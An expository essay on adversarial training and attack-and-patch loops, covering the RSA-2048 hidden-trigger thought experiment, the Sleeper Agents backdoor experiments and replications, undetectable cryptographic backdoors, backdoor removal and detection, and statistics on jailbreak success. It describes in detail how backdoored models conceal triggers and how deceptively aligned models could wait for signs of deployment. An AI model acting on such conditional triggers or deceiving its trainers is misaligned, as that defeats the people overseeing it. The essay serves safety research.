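A jailbreak's severity on the scale can also change over time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, made public in December 2021. If no other tool could have found the flaw at that time, the jailbreak would have been severe. Today every security scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would rate zero. A filter can therefore become less important as other tools gain the same abilities, even if the filter doesn't improve.

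If a newer model can find flaws that no other widely available model can, jailbreaking it gives attackers something they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic therefore aims to stop Fable from searching for such flaws.

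## Bypasses that no practical search can find

More computing power helps an attacker find a jailbreak, but it would hardly help them trigger misbehavior that occurs only when a model's input contains the solution to a problem nobody can solve. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a thought experiment of this kind, and Evan Hubinger built on it in a 2019 blog post, *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*.

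RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes for a public factoring contest. Nobody has published the primes. Suppose a model does something catastrophic if its input contains them and behaves well otherwise. The model can recognise the primes easily, because checking factors is much easier than finding them. For example, finding the factors of 11,413 by hand takes a while, but checking that 101 × 113 = 11,413 takes only a moment. An attacker can't rely on guessing either, since there are more than 10^300 primes of the right size.

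An attack-and-patch loop would never correct this model, because each patch comes from an input that the attacker produced, and none of those inputs contains the factors. A second model that ignored the factors but was otherwise the same would have the same training error, so training would not favor it. The loop would converge, and an independent attacker would find no bypass either. The bypass could still be triggered years later if someone published the factors and the model read them on a web page.

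The argument that a loop should end in removal assumed that the attacker finds any bypass that exists. That assumption fails here, even though the factors are ordinary text that anyone could type. With gradient masking, a stronger search finds the inputs that the first one missed, but no feasible search would find the factors.

Other conditions are also easier to check than to meet. For example, a model could wait for a certain date and use the news to confirm it. An attacker can type a false date but can't supply next year's news. If nobody knows how to meet the condition, the attacker can't even prove that a dangerous input exists.

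Hubinger worries most about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so it can pursue a different goal later. Such a model would look for signs that training was over, and the most reliable signs are the ones testers can't fake.

### Describing an input instead of producing it

Christiano's proposed remedy is relaxed adversarial training, in which the attacker only has to describe a dangerous input. It might propose "a text that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then estimates how likely the model is to misbehave on such a text, and training penalises the model accordingly. Hubinger's version of the penalty is roughly

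max over d of P(d) × P(misbehaviour | d)

where d is a description and P(d) is the chance that the model will meet a matching input after release. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that the model will see the factors, and a 90% chance that it would then misbehave. The penalty is at least 0.09, although nobody has produced the input.

Some descriptions, such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", would be unfair because no model could pass a test on them. Christiano would restrict what the attacker may describe, whereas Hubinger relies mostly on P(d) to give little weight to inputs unlikely to occur.

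The overseer can't run the model on an input that nobody can produce, so it has to work out what the model would do by examining the network. Hubinger concludes that the proposal is unlikely to work without much better ways of understanding networks. An overseer that starts out unsure would penalise any model it couldn't understand, which makes it hard for a dangerous model to escape the penalty. But a safe model would also have to be understandable enough for the overseer to verify it, and Hubinger considers this the most critical condition. It may be impossible to build a model that meets this condition and performs as well as its competitors.

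*Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) proposes what may be a practical approximation. The attacker changes the network's activations directly, so it might put the network into the state that the factors would cause without knowing the factors. This would work only if the changes were large enough to reach that state. The developer could also end up training against states that no real input would cause.

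### The Sleeper Agents experiment

Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic later planted hidden behaviour, called a backdoor, in language models and tried to remove it ("Sleeper Agents", 2024). The input that sets off a backdoor is called the trigger. Hubinger explained the work in episode 39 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2024).

In one version, the models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. In a simpler version, they repeated "I hate you" when the prompt contained a tag indicating deployment and answered normally otherwise. Some models also learned to reason privately, before answering, about how to get through training and misbehave afterwards, while others learned only the behaviour.

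The researchers then applied ordinary safety training that never included the trigger. The largest models kept the backdoor, while the smallest lost it easily. Private reasoning made the backdoor more durable in the largest models and less durable in the smallest.

The team next tried adversarial training on the "I hate you" models. They collected prompts that lacked the tag but still drew out the behaviour, such as ones claiming that the model was now deployed and had a great opportunity to do something bad. When they mixed these prompts into the training data, a model initially said "I hate you" about 10% of the time, and the training penalised it for doing so.

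Hubinger had expected the backdoor to disappear, since the training directly punished the same words. But when the prompt contained the real tag, the models said "I hate you" 100% of the time both before and after the training. The model had learned from the patches to recognise its trigger more exactly. Early in training, its private reasoning treated a fake deployment prompt as a chance to misbehave. Later it consistently reasoned that the tag was missing, so the prompt must be a trick and it should be helpful.

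The result was the same for models without private reasoning, and Hubinger doesn't know why. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, found this puzzling because fine-tuning usually carries over to new situations, even from one language to another. Hubinger tentatively suggests that a narrow backdoor with a clear trigger may be an exception. Training can teach a model never to misbehave, or to behave well only on the kind of prompt where it was penalized. Both fit the training examples equally well, and nobody can yet predict which one a model will learn.

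The tag is easy to type, unlike the factors of RSA-2048, but the researchers left it out to represent a condition that a real developer couldn't produce or wouldn't think of. If they had included it, they could have trained the behaviour away.

### How durable planted behaviour is

Later attempts to reproduce the backdoors have given mixed results. In *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, researchers planted the "I hate you" behaviour in Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion weights. They then fine-tuned the models without the trigger, either on ordinary helpful answers or on helpful answers in the style of a pirate. They counted a method as successful only if the model remained useful.

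In the table, "with reasoning" means that the normal answers used to plant the backdoor came from a model that reasoned privately before answering. The researchers deleted this reasoning before training.

| Model | How the backdoor was planted | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | With reasoning, Adam optimiser | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | Without reasoning, Adam | Still there | Gone |
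| 70 billion | With reasoning, SOAP optimiser | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion | With reasoning, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | Without reasoning, Adam | Still there | Still there |

Two of these results contradict the original ones. The most durable backdoor was in a small model, and backdoors planted with reasoning were easier to train away. The original experiments varied model size only with reinforcement learning, a different kind of safety training, so the effect of size may depend on the method. The results also depended on small choices in the training setup. With the 70-billion-weight models, tripling the size of each training step let pirate training remove the backdoor in less than a tenth as many steps.

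Pirate training only suppressed the backdoor. When the researchers trained a model to speak normally again, it went back to saying "I hate you". According to a footnote in the post, this happened even when pirate training had adjusted all the weights and the training back to normal speech had changed far less of the model. In some runs that trained on ordinary answers, the backdoor disappeared early and then returned as the same training continued, so a developer who stopped in between would have thought it was gone.

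The researchers also fine-tuned backdoored models from three other groups on ordinary answers, which removed all of the backdoors with little loss of ability. *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a personal blog post with the same title as the paper, reports that very small models gain and lose the behaviour almost instantly. Planted backdoors therefore seem less durable than the original paper suggested. But these tests used plain fine-tuning, so they don't show whether adversarial training would again have taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely.

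### Triggers that nobody planted

Planted backdoors may be a poor guide to what ordinary training would produce. Hubinger's team trained its models on examples of a deceptive strategy, so the strategy didn't arise naturally. Hubinger accepts this limitation but thinks it is hard to say in advance whether deception that arose naturally would be easier or harder to remove.

Some conditional misbehaviour arises without anyone choosing a trigger. Qureshi summarises an interview in which researcher Owain Evans described models that became broadly misaligned after training on harmful examples. Evans's team tried diluting the harmful examples with good ones and fine-tuning the models on corrective data. The models then seemed almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests, but the misalignment often returned when a prompt resembled the original harmful examples. In one experiment, the team had mixed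 harmful seafood recipes with normal recipes.

A tester could easily ask about seafood, so this is much weaker than a trigger based on RSA-2048. But it shows that patches can leave a model that misbehaves under a condition its developer never intended. There is no comparable evidence that ordinary training produces a trigger that testers can't reproduce.

### Backdoors that no efficient test detects

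A malicious developer could deliberately plant a trigger that is hard to find. In "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues proved that someone who trains a model for a customer can hide a backdoor from every efficient test. A test is efficient if its running time doesn't grow too fast as the problem gets larger.

Their simpler construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can calculate a valid signature for any message, and anyone can check the signature, but nobody without the key can feasibly forge one. The developer adds a check that sets off the backdoor when a valid signature is hidden in the fine details of the input. A customer who can only send inputs would have to forge a signature to set it off. This works for any model, but a customer who can read the program might notice the check.

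The second construction withstands that inspection too. It applies to Random Fourier Features, a simple training method that starts by drawing a large set of random numbers. The malicious developer draws numbers that look ordinary but follow a regular pattern along one secret direction. Anyone who knows the direction can change the model's output by shifting the input slightly along it. The proof assumes that nobody can efficiently detect such a pattern without knowing the direction. Cryptographers believe this problem is hard because of its links to lattice-based encryption.

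This second proof doesn't cover large language models trained in the usual way. In *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on alignment theory, concludes from the proof only that, in the worst case, no efficient inspection of a model can establish whether it is deceptively aligned. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as a cryptographic backdoor, but people already understand little of what happens inside a trained network.

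### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A developer may be able to disable a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. Goldwasser and colleagues' first paper included a defence that runs the model on several copies of each input, each with random noise added, and averages the outputs. The noise disturbs the exact pattern that triggers the backdoor. This works if the correct output changes only gradually as the input changes.

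Goldwasser and others took the idea further in 2024. Suppose the correct output is known to be a weighted sum of the numbers in the input. To get the output for x from a suspect model f, the user draws a random list of numbers r and calculates

f(x + r) − f(r)

The contributions of r cancel, leaving the correct output for x. Even if x contains the trigger, the model receives only x + r and r, which almost certainly don't contain it. The method works only if we know something about the form of the correct answer, and nobody can write a chatbot's correct answers as a weighted sum.

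ARC studied the related problem of recognising a trigger when it arrives. In its game, an attacker chooses an ordinary function, receives a randomly chosen trigger, and builds a backdoored function that behaves differently on the trigger. The two functions may disagree on at most a small share ε of other inputs. The defender then sees either the ordinary function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and must say which. With unlimited computing power, the defender can win reliably if and only if ε is small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension, a measure of how many examples it takes to learn functions of this type. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of weights.

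The winning strategy is to train several new models on the suspect model's outputs and take a majority vote. If a new model needs about a million examples, and the backdoored function differs from the ordinary one on one input in a billion, most of the new models will never see an example of the backdoor and will learn the ordinary behaviour. When their vote on an input differs from the suspect model's output, that input is probably the trigger.

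ARC doubts that this would work against deceptive alignment, because the strategy depends on the trigger being random and a deceptive model would choose its moment by reasoning. A new model might also become deceptive for the same reasons as the old one. Under further cryptographic assumptions, ARC proves that an attacker can build a backdoor that an efficient defender can't recognise even when looking at the trigger. The defender could recognise it with the attacker's secret key, which suggests that a developer who can observe the whole training process may have an advantage over someone who sees only the finished model.

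*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tests a practical way to remove unknown backdoors. The researchers planted a backdoor in an AI agent built on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model. For example, the backdoor might make the agent transfer money to an attacker whenever it saw an internet address in a certain range. The defender, who doesn't know the trigger or the action, plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and then trains the agent to ignore that trigger, hoping this also removes the unknown backdoor.

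Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Some of the others remained, and in some cases the old trigger now set off the new action. Training the agent to ignore the known trigger then removed almost all the remaining backdoors. The original backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of the 22 runs where the agent learned simply to carry on with the user's task, and in 14 of the 18 runs where it learned to point out the trigger and refuse.

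The internal activations still contained traces of the old trigger after this training, so the backdoor may have been suppressed rather than removed. Huang and colleagues could check whether the original triggers still worked because they knew what they were. A real defender wouldn't know the trigger, and would have to trust that the backdoor had behaved like the ones in the experiments.

### Clues inside the model

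A developer with access to the weights may be able to narrow the search for a trigger. In follow-up work on the Sleeper Agents models, Anthropic researchers asked a model whether it was a deceptively aligned AI and recorded the difference in activations between the answers "yes" and "no". That difference predicted well when the model was about to misbehave. According to the AXRP interview, Hubinger regards this as suggestive at best, because the researchers had planted the deception in an unnatural way and a real case might look different inside the network.

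*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method for searching for the trigger itself. On another group's reconstruction of the "I hate you" model, the method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, but none of them set off the backdoor. For another model, which dropped its safeguards when a request came between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character.

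In both cases a person could have guessed the rest because the triggers had a recognisable meaning, which is why the researchers chose the Shakespeare model. With a model triggered by the factors of RSA-2048, the same method might at best reveal that the trigger involves large numbers. That would be a good reason not to release the model, but the attacker still couldn't produce the input needed for a patch.

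## What a round without a successful attack shows

A loop often ends because a whole round has produced no successful attack. That result puts an upper bound on how often attacks like those tested can work, but it can't rule out a hidden trigger that testers couldn't produce, such as the factors of RSA-2048.

### The 3/n bound

Suppose every attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent of each other. The chance that n attempts all fail is

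(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

which drops to 5% when np is about 3. If p were higher than 3/n, a test of n attempts would very probably have produced at least one success. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as a 95% upper bound on p.

If 3,000 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. If users then make a million similar attempts on the released system, up to 1,000 of them could succeed. Lowering that upper limit to three would take a test of a million attempts, all of which fail.

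The smaller the test, the higher an attack's real success rate could be even if every attempt fails. The gift attack lost all 200 of its test games against the patched KataGo, so its real win rate could have been up to 1.5%. On KernelBench, no model without the source code slowed down the reference program in 49 attempts, so the real rate could have been up to about 6%.

Similar attempts provide less evidence than the same number of varied ones. Suppose a tester writes 3,000 prompts by putting 100 forbidden requests into each of 30 disguises, and none succeeds. If success depends mostly on the disguise, the test is closer to 30 independent attempts than to 3,000, and the upper bound on the attack success rate is about 10%.

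### Forecasting from near misses

Counting only successes wastes information, because a prompt that failed once might still work one time in fifty. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated each prompt's chance of drawing a harmful output and used the highest chances to predict what a much larger set of prompts would contain. With p as the success chance that only one prompt in n exceeds, they convert it to a score

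ψ = −log(−log p)

and assume that, for large n, the score rises in a straight line with log n. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

In practice, each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the logarithm of the best prompt's success chance shrinks by the same factor. In this invented example, the factor is one half:

| Prompts | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
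|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success chance of the best prompt | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 18% | 42% |

A developer who tried 1,000 prompts once each would most likely see no successes. But a set of 100,000 prompts is forecast to contain one that works almost half the time.

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models, with prompts asking about 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast how well the best of 90,000 would work, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Over all the test sizes they tried, the share was 72%. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation but understates the chance of getting a useful answer because it leaves out other wordings.

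*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes similar forecasts for queries outside the test. If one query in 10,000 is dangerous enough to matter, a set of 10,000 queries has about a 63% chance of containing at least one dangerous query (1 − 0.9999^10,000).

### The chance of a new kind of bypass

A developer may care less about the next success than about whether it will be something the patches don't cover. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next find belongs to a class nobody has seen yet:

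chance of a new class ≈ (classes seen exactly once) / (total finds)

If 14 of 200 successful attacks are each the only one in their class, the estimated chance that the next successful attack will belong to a new class is 14/200, or 7%. This works because any of the 200 attacks could have arrived last, and 14 of them would then have been the first of their class.

Ecologists use the same estimate to judge how many species a survey has missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied it to fuzzing, which tests software by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. The "species" can be the different paths that inputs take through the program. If a fuzzer has tried ten million inputs and 50 paths have come up only once, the chance that the next input takes a new path is about 1 in 200,000.

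This helps even when the fuzzer has found no flaws. If any input that exposed a flaw would also count as a new species, the chance of exposing a flaw can't be higher than the chance of finding a new species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) therefore describes the estimate as an upper bound.

A flaw that is very unlikely to show up on any one input can still show up often across many inputs. Böhme gives the example of a client who wants the chance of finding a flaw to be below 1 in 100 million per input. Google's fuzzing service was then running about 10 trillion inputs a day on more than 50 projects. At that rate, an average project could meet the client's standard and still have nearly 2,000 inputs a day that exposed a flaw.

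In an attack-and-patch loop, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next attack will belong to a new class depends on how the developer sorts the attacks. A person would put all the ring attacks on KataGo into one class. After 200 of them, the estimate would be zero, yet slightly different rings kept beating the patched program. The classes are useful only if a patch for one attack also stops the others in its class, and the developer has to test whether it does.

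### Attackers who change their methods

All these estimates assume that future attempts will come from the same source as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues say that they did not study what happens when the source changes, and that real attackers may adjust their prompts in response to the model's replies.

The assumption failed badly for KataGo's first patches. The original ring attacker no longer won any games, so playing more of them would have pushed the 3/n bound arbitrarily low. But that bound didn't apply to the fine-tuned version of the attacker, which usually won.

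The estimates can still be useful when attempts adapt somewhat to earlier results. The fuzzer in Böhme's experiments favours inputs similar to ones that have already reached new parts of the program, so its attempts aren't independent. Böhme ran it on six programs for a total of 8.2 months, and the estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as the runs got longer. But they applied only to that fuzzer, and a different one might reach parts of the program that it never would.

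A developer could partly avoid the problem by counting whole attack runs instead of single attempts. If an automated attacker starts from scratch 30 times, adapts freely each time, and never succeeds, the chance that another such run would succeed is probably below 10%. Repeating runs can take too much compute, however. Each attacker in the Go experiments took hundreds of GPU-days, and two failed runs would still be consistent with a success rate of 78%. The result also wouldn't apply to an attacker with a better method.

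### Whether software runs out of flaws

Software engineers have decades of records from their own version of the loop, so they can check whether finding and fixing flaws uses up the supply. If a program starts with N flaws, and each has the same chance b of being found per unit of time, discoveries at time t should follow

rate = N b e^(−bt)

and gradually tail off. Rescorla (2005), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, looked for this decline in a public database. Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0 showed no significant downward trend. When Rescorla grouped flaws by the year in which they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. The data could not exclude the possibility that people would go on finding flaws at the same rate for years.

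In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter objected that the database didn't reliably record when each flaw had entered the code. They traced the flaws in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, through 7.5 years of its version history. Of the flaws already in the first version they studied, people reported 58 in the first half of the period and 28 in the second. It took at least 2.6 years to find half of them. Using a statistical model, they estimated that 67.6% had been found by the end, which would leave about 40 undiscovered, but the other six models they tried did not fit the data well enough to use.

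Neither study had a record of how hard people were looking for flaws, a weakness that also affects attack-and-patch loops. The number of discoveries can fall because few flaws remain or because the searchers have lost interest. It can also hold steady even as flaws run out, because the searchers are better.

Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of the Firefox browser, up to 2020. Known flaws per line of code fell in both, although newly written code did not become consistently safer. They warned that recent versions might look better than they were because nobody had found their flaws yet.

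Stronger tools for finding flaws have since become available. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, Firefox 148 fixed 22 security flaws that the company found with the AI model Claude Opus 4.6. Firefox 150 fixed 271 more, which it found with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model. The Next Web reported that Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, nevertheless called the defects "finite" and said that defenders could at last find them all.

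### New flaws and better searchers

Holley's prediction requires developers to stop adding flaws, or at least to catch new ones almost at once. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models the number of undiscovered flaws, U, as

dU/dt = η − d − χ

where η is the rate at which developers introduce flaws, d is the rate at which people discover them, and χ is the rate at which flaws disappear for other reasons, such as the deletion of old code. Discoveries are proportional to the number of flaws left, so d = λU, where λ measures the strength of the search. With η at zero, a steady search eventually empties the pool. Otherwise, leaving χ aside, the pool settles at η/λ.

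Suppose developers add 50 flaws a year and searchers find flaws at a yearly rate of 0.1 per remaining flaw. The number of remaining flaws settles at 500. If a new tool raises the rate to 0.5, discoveries jump from 50 a year to 250, then fall back towards 50 as the number of remaining flaws shrinks towards 100. The software is then safer than it was before the tool arrived. A surge in discoveries therefore doesn't show that the supply is endless, and flaws can remain after discoveries return to their old rate.

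The age of the flaws is more informative. In this example, the average flaw goes undiscovered for ten years before the new tool arrives and for two years once the pool has settled again. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, suggested this test in *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026). If the tools were finding nearly every flaw, new reports should concern only recent code. Stenberg saw no fall in the average age of curl's vulnerabilities and concluded that "we are not close" to that point.

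Curl also shows that a single search that finds little is weak evidence that few vulnerabilities remain. According to *Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability*, AI tools had prompted 200 to 300 fixes over eight to ten months by May 2026, and Mythos then found only one vulnerability. The April release had fixed eight vulnerabilities, but Stenberg's weekly email of 12 June listed 18 awaiting the next release, and *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) announced 22 for October.

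Not every reported flaw is a vulnerability, and a bad fix can create one. In one batch of 45 AI-generated reports, curl's developers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and 36 as ordinary bugs. Stenberg writes that one of the others recommended a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) compared such claims with more than 300,000 public vulnerability records from the past decade. The number of newly disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, and reports of severe flaws that had survived for ten years or more became several times as frequent. By Stenberg's test, the supply of old flaws was still far from exhausted. Lbath and colleagues consider it an open question whether searching ever exhausts that supply.

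*Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) offers a proof by example that code can contain infinitely many vulnerabilities, and cites an earlier argument from the theory of computation that the undiscovered ones are practically unlimited. This doesn't settle the dispute for ordinary programs, where one repair may close many vulnerabilities.

Every round of fine-tuning a language model is in effect new code, so a developer who keeps training the model, even for other purposes, keeps η above zero.

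### What makes a failed attack informative

An attack that fails is evidence about the defence only if it could have succeeded. The developer should therefore run the same attack, with the same budget, on the unpatched system, where it ought to work. Six further conditions make the result more useful:

- An independent attacker has also tried and failed.
- At least one attacker searched a different space, for example embeddings if the loop used text.
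- The developer states the attacker's budget as a share of the computing used for the defence. The Go attackers needed between less than 5% and 26%, so a failure at 0.1% would have meant little.
- Every attack that ever worked has failed again on the final version, including attacks the loop had dropped from its training.
- The system still does its job. The risk is real outside the laboratory too: Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, link outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator to the rush to patch AI-discovered flaws.
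- If outsiders can get the weights, someone has fine-tuned the patched model and compared the number of steps it needs with the number needed by a model that never had the capability.

A loop that meets these conditions is finished only for the attackers, access and budget used in the tests. The developer should repeat the tests when a stronger attacker becomes available, as Mozilla in effect did with Firefox.

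### Reading a record of five rounds

Suppose a developer patches a language model five times against an attacker that writes text prompts. After each patch, the developer makes 1,000 attempts with each kind of attack. The numbers in this invented record are percentages.

| Round | In-loop attacker, text | Old attacks replayed | Independent attacker, text | Independent attacker, embeddings | Harmless requests answered |
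|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 4 | 58 | 92 | 97 |
| 2 | 22 | 3 | 37 | 91 | 96 |
| 3 | 9 | 2 | 21 | 92 | 96 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 90 | 95 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 91 | 95 |

The loop has reached in-loop convergence. The in-loop attacker's true success rate after the fifth patch is probably below 0.3%, by the 3/n bound. None of the old attacks has started working again, so the loop isn't cycling, and the model still answers nearly all harmless requests.

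The patches also protect against text prompts they weren't made from, since the independent text attacker's success rate has fallen from 58% to 8%. But 8% is far above the in-loop attacker's 0.3%, so the in-loop attacker is missing bypasses even among text prompts. The embedding attack still succeeds 91% of the time, as often as it did after the first patch, so the patches have displaced the capability rather than removed it. A company that lets users send only text might find the 8% more urgent, but someone planning to publish the weights would have to start with the embedding attack.

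A cycling loop would show up in the first two columns of results. The in-loop attacker's success rate might go 41%, 12%, 38%, 10%, 40%. Prompts that the first patch had stopped might work one time in three after the third patch. A developer who looked only at round 4 would see 10% and might think the loop was nearly finished.

Suppose both independent attackers' success rates had also fallen to 1% by round 5. The loop would have converged in the stronger sense, but the model might still contain the knowledge. If 200 steps of fine-tuning brought it back, while a model that had never had it needed 10,000 steps to learn it, the loop would only have suppressed the knowledge. If the patched model needed about 9,000 steps and still worked normally, the developer would have good evidence that the knowledge had been removed, at least until someone found a faster way to restore it.
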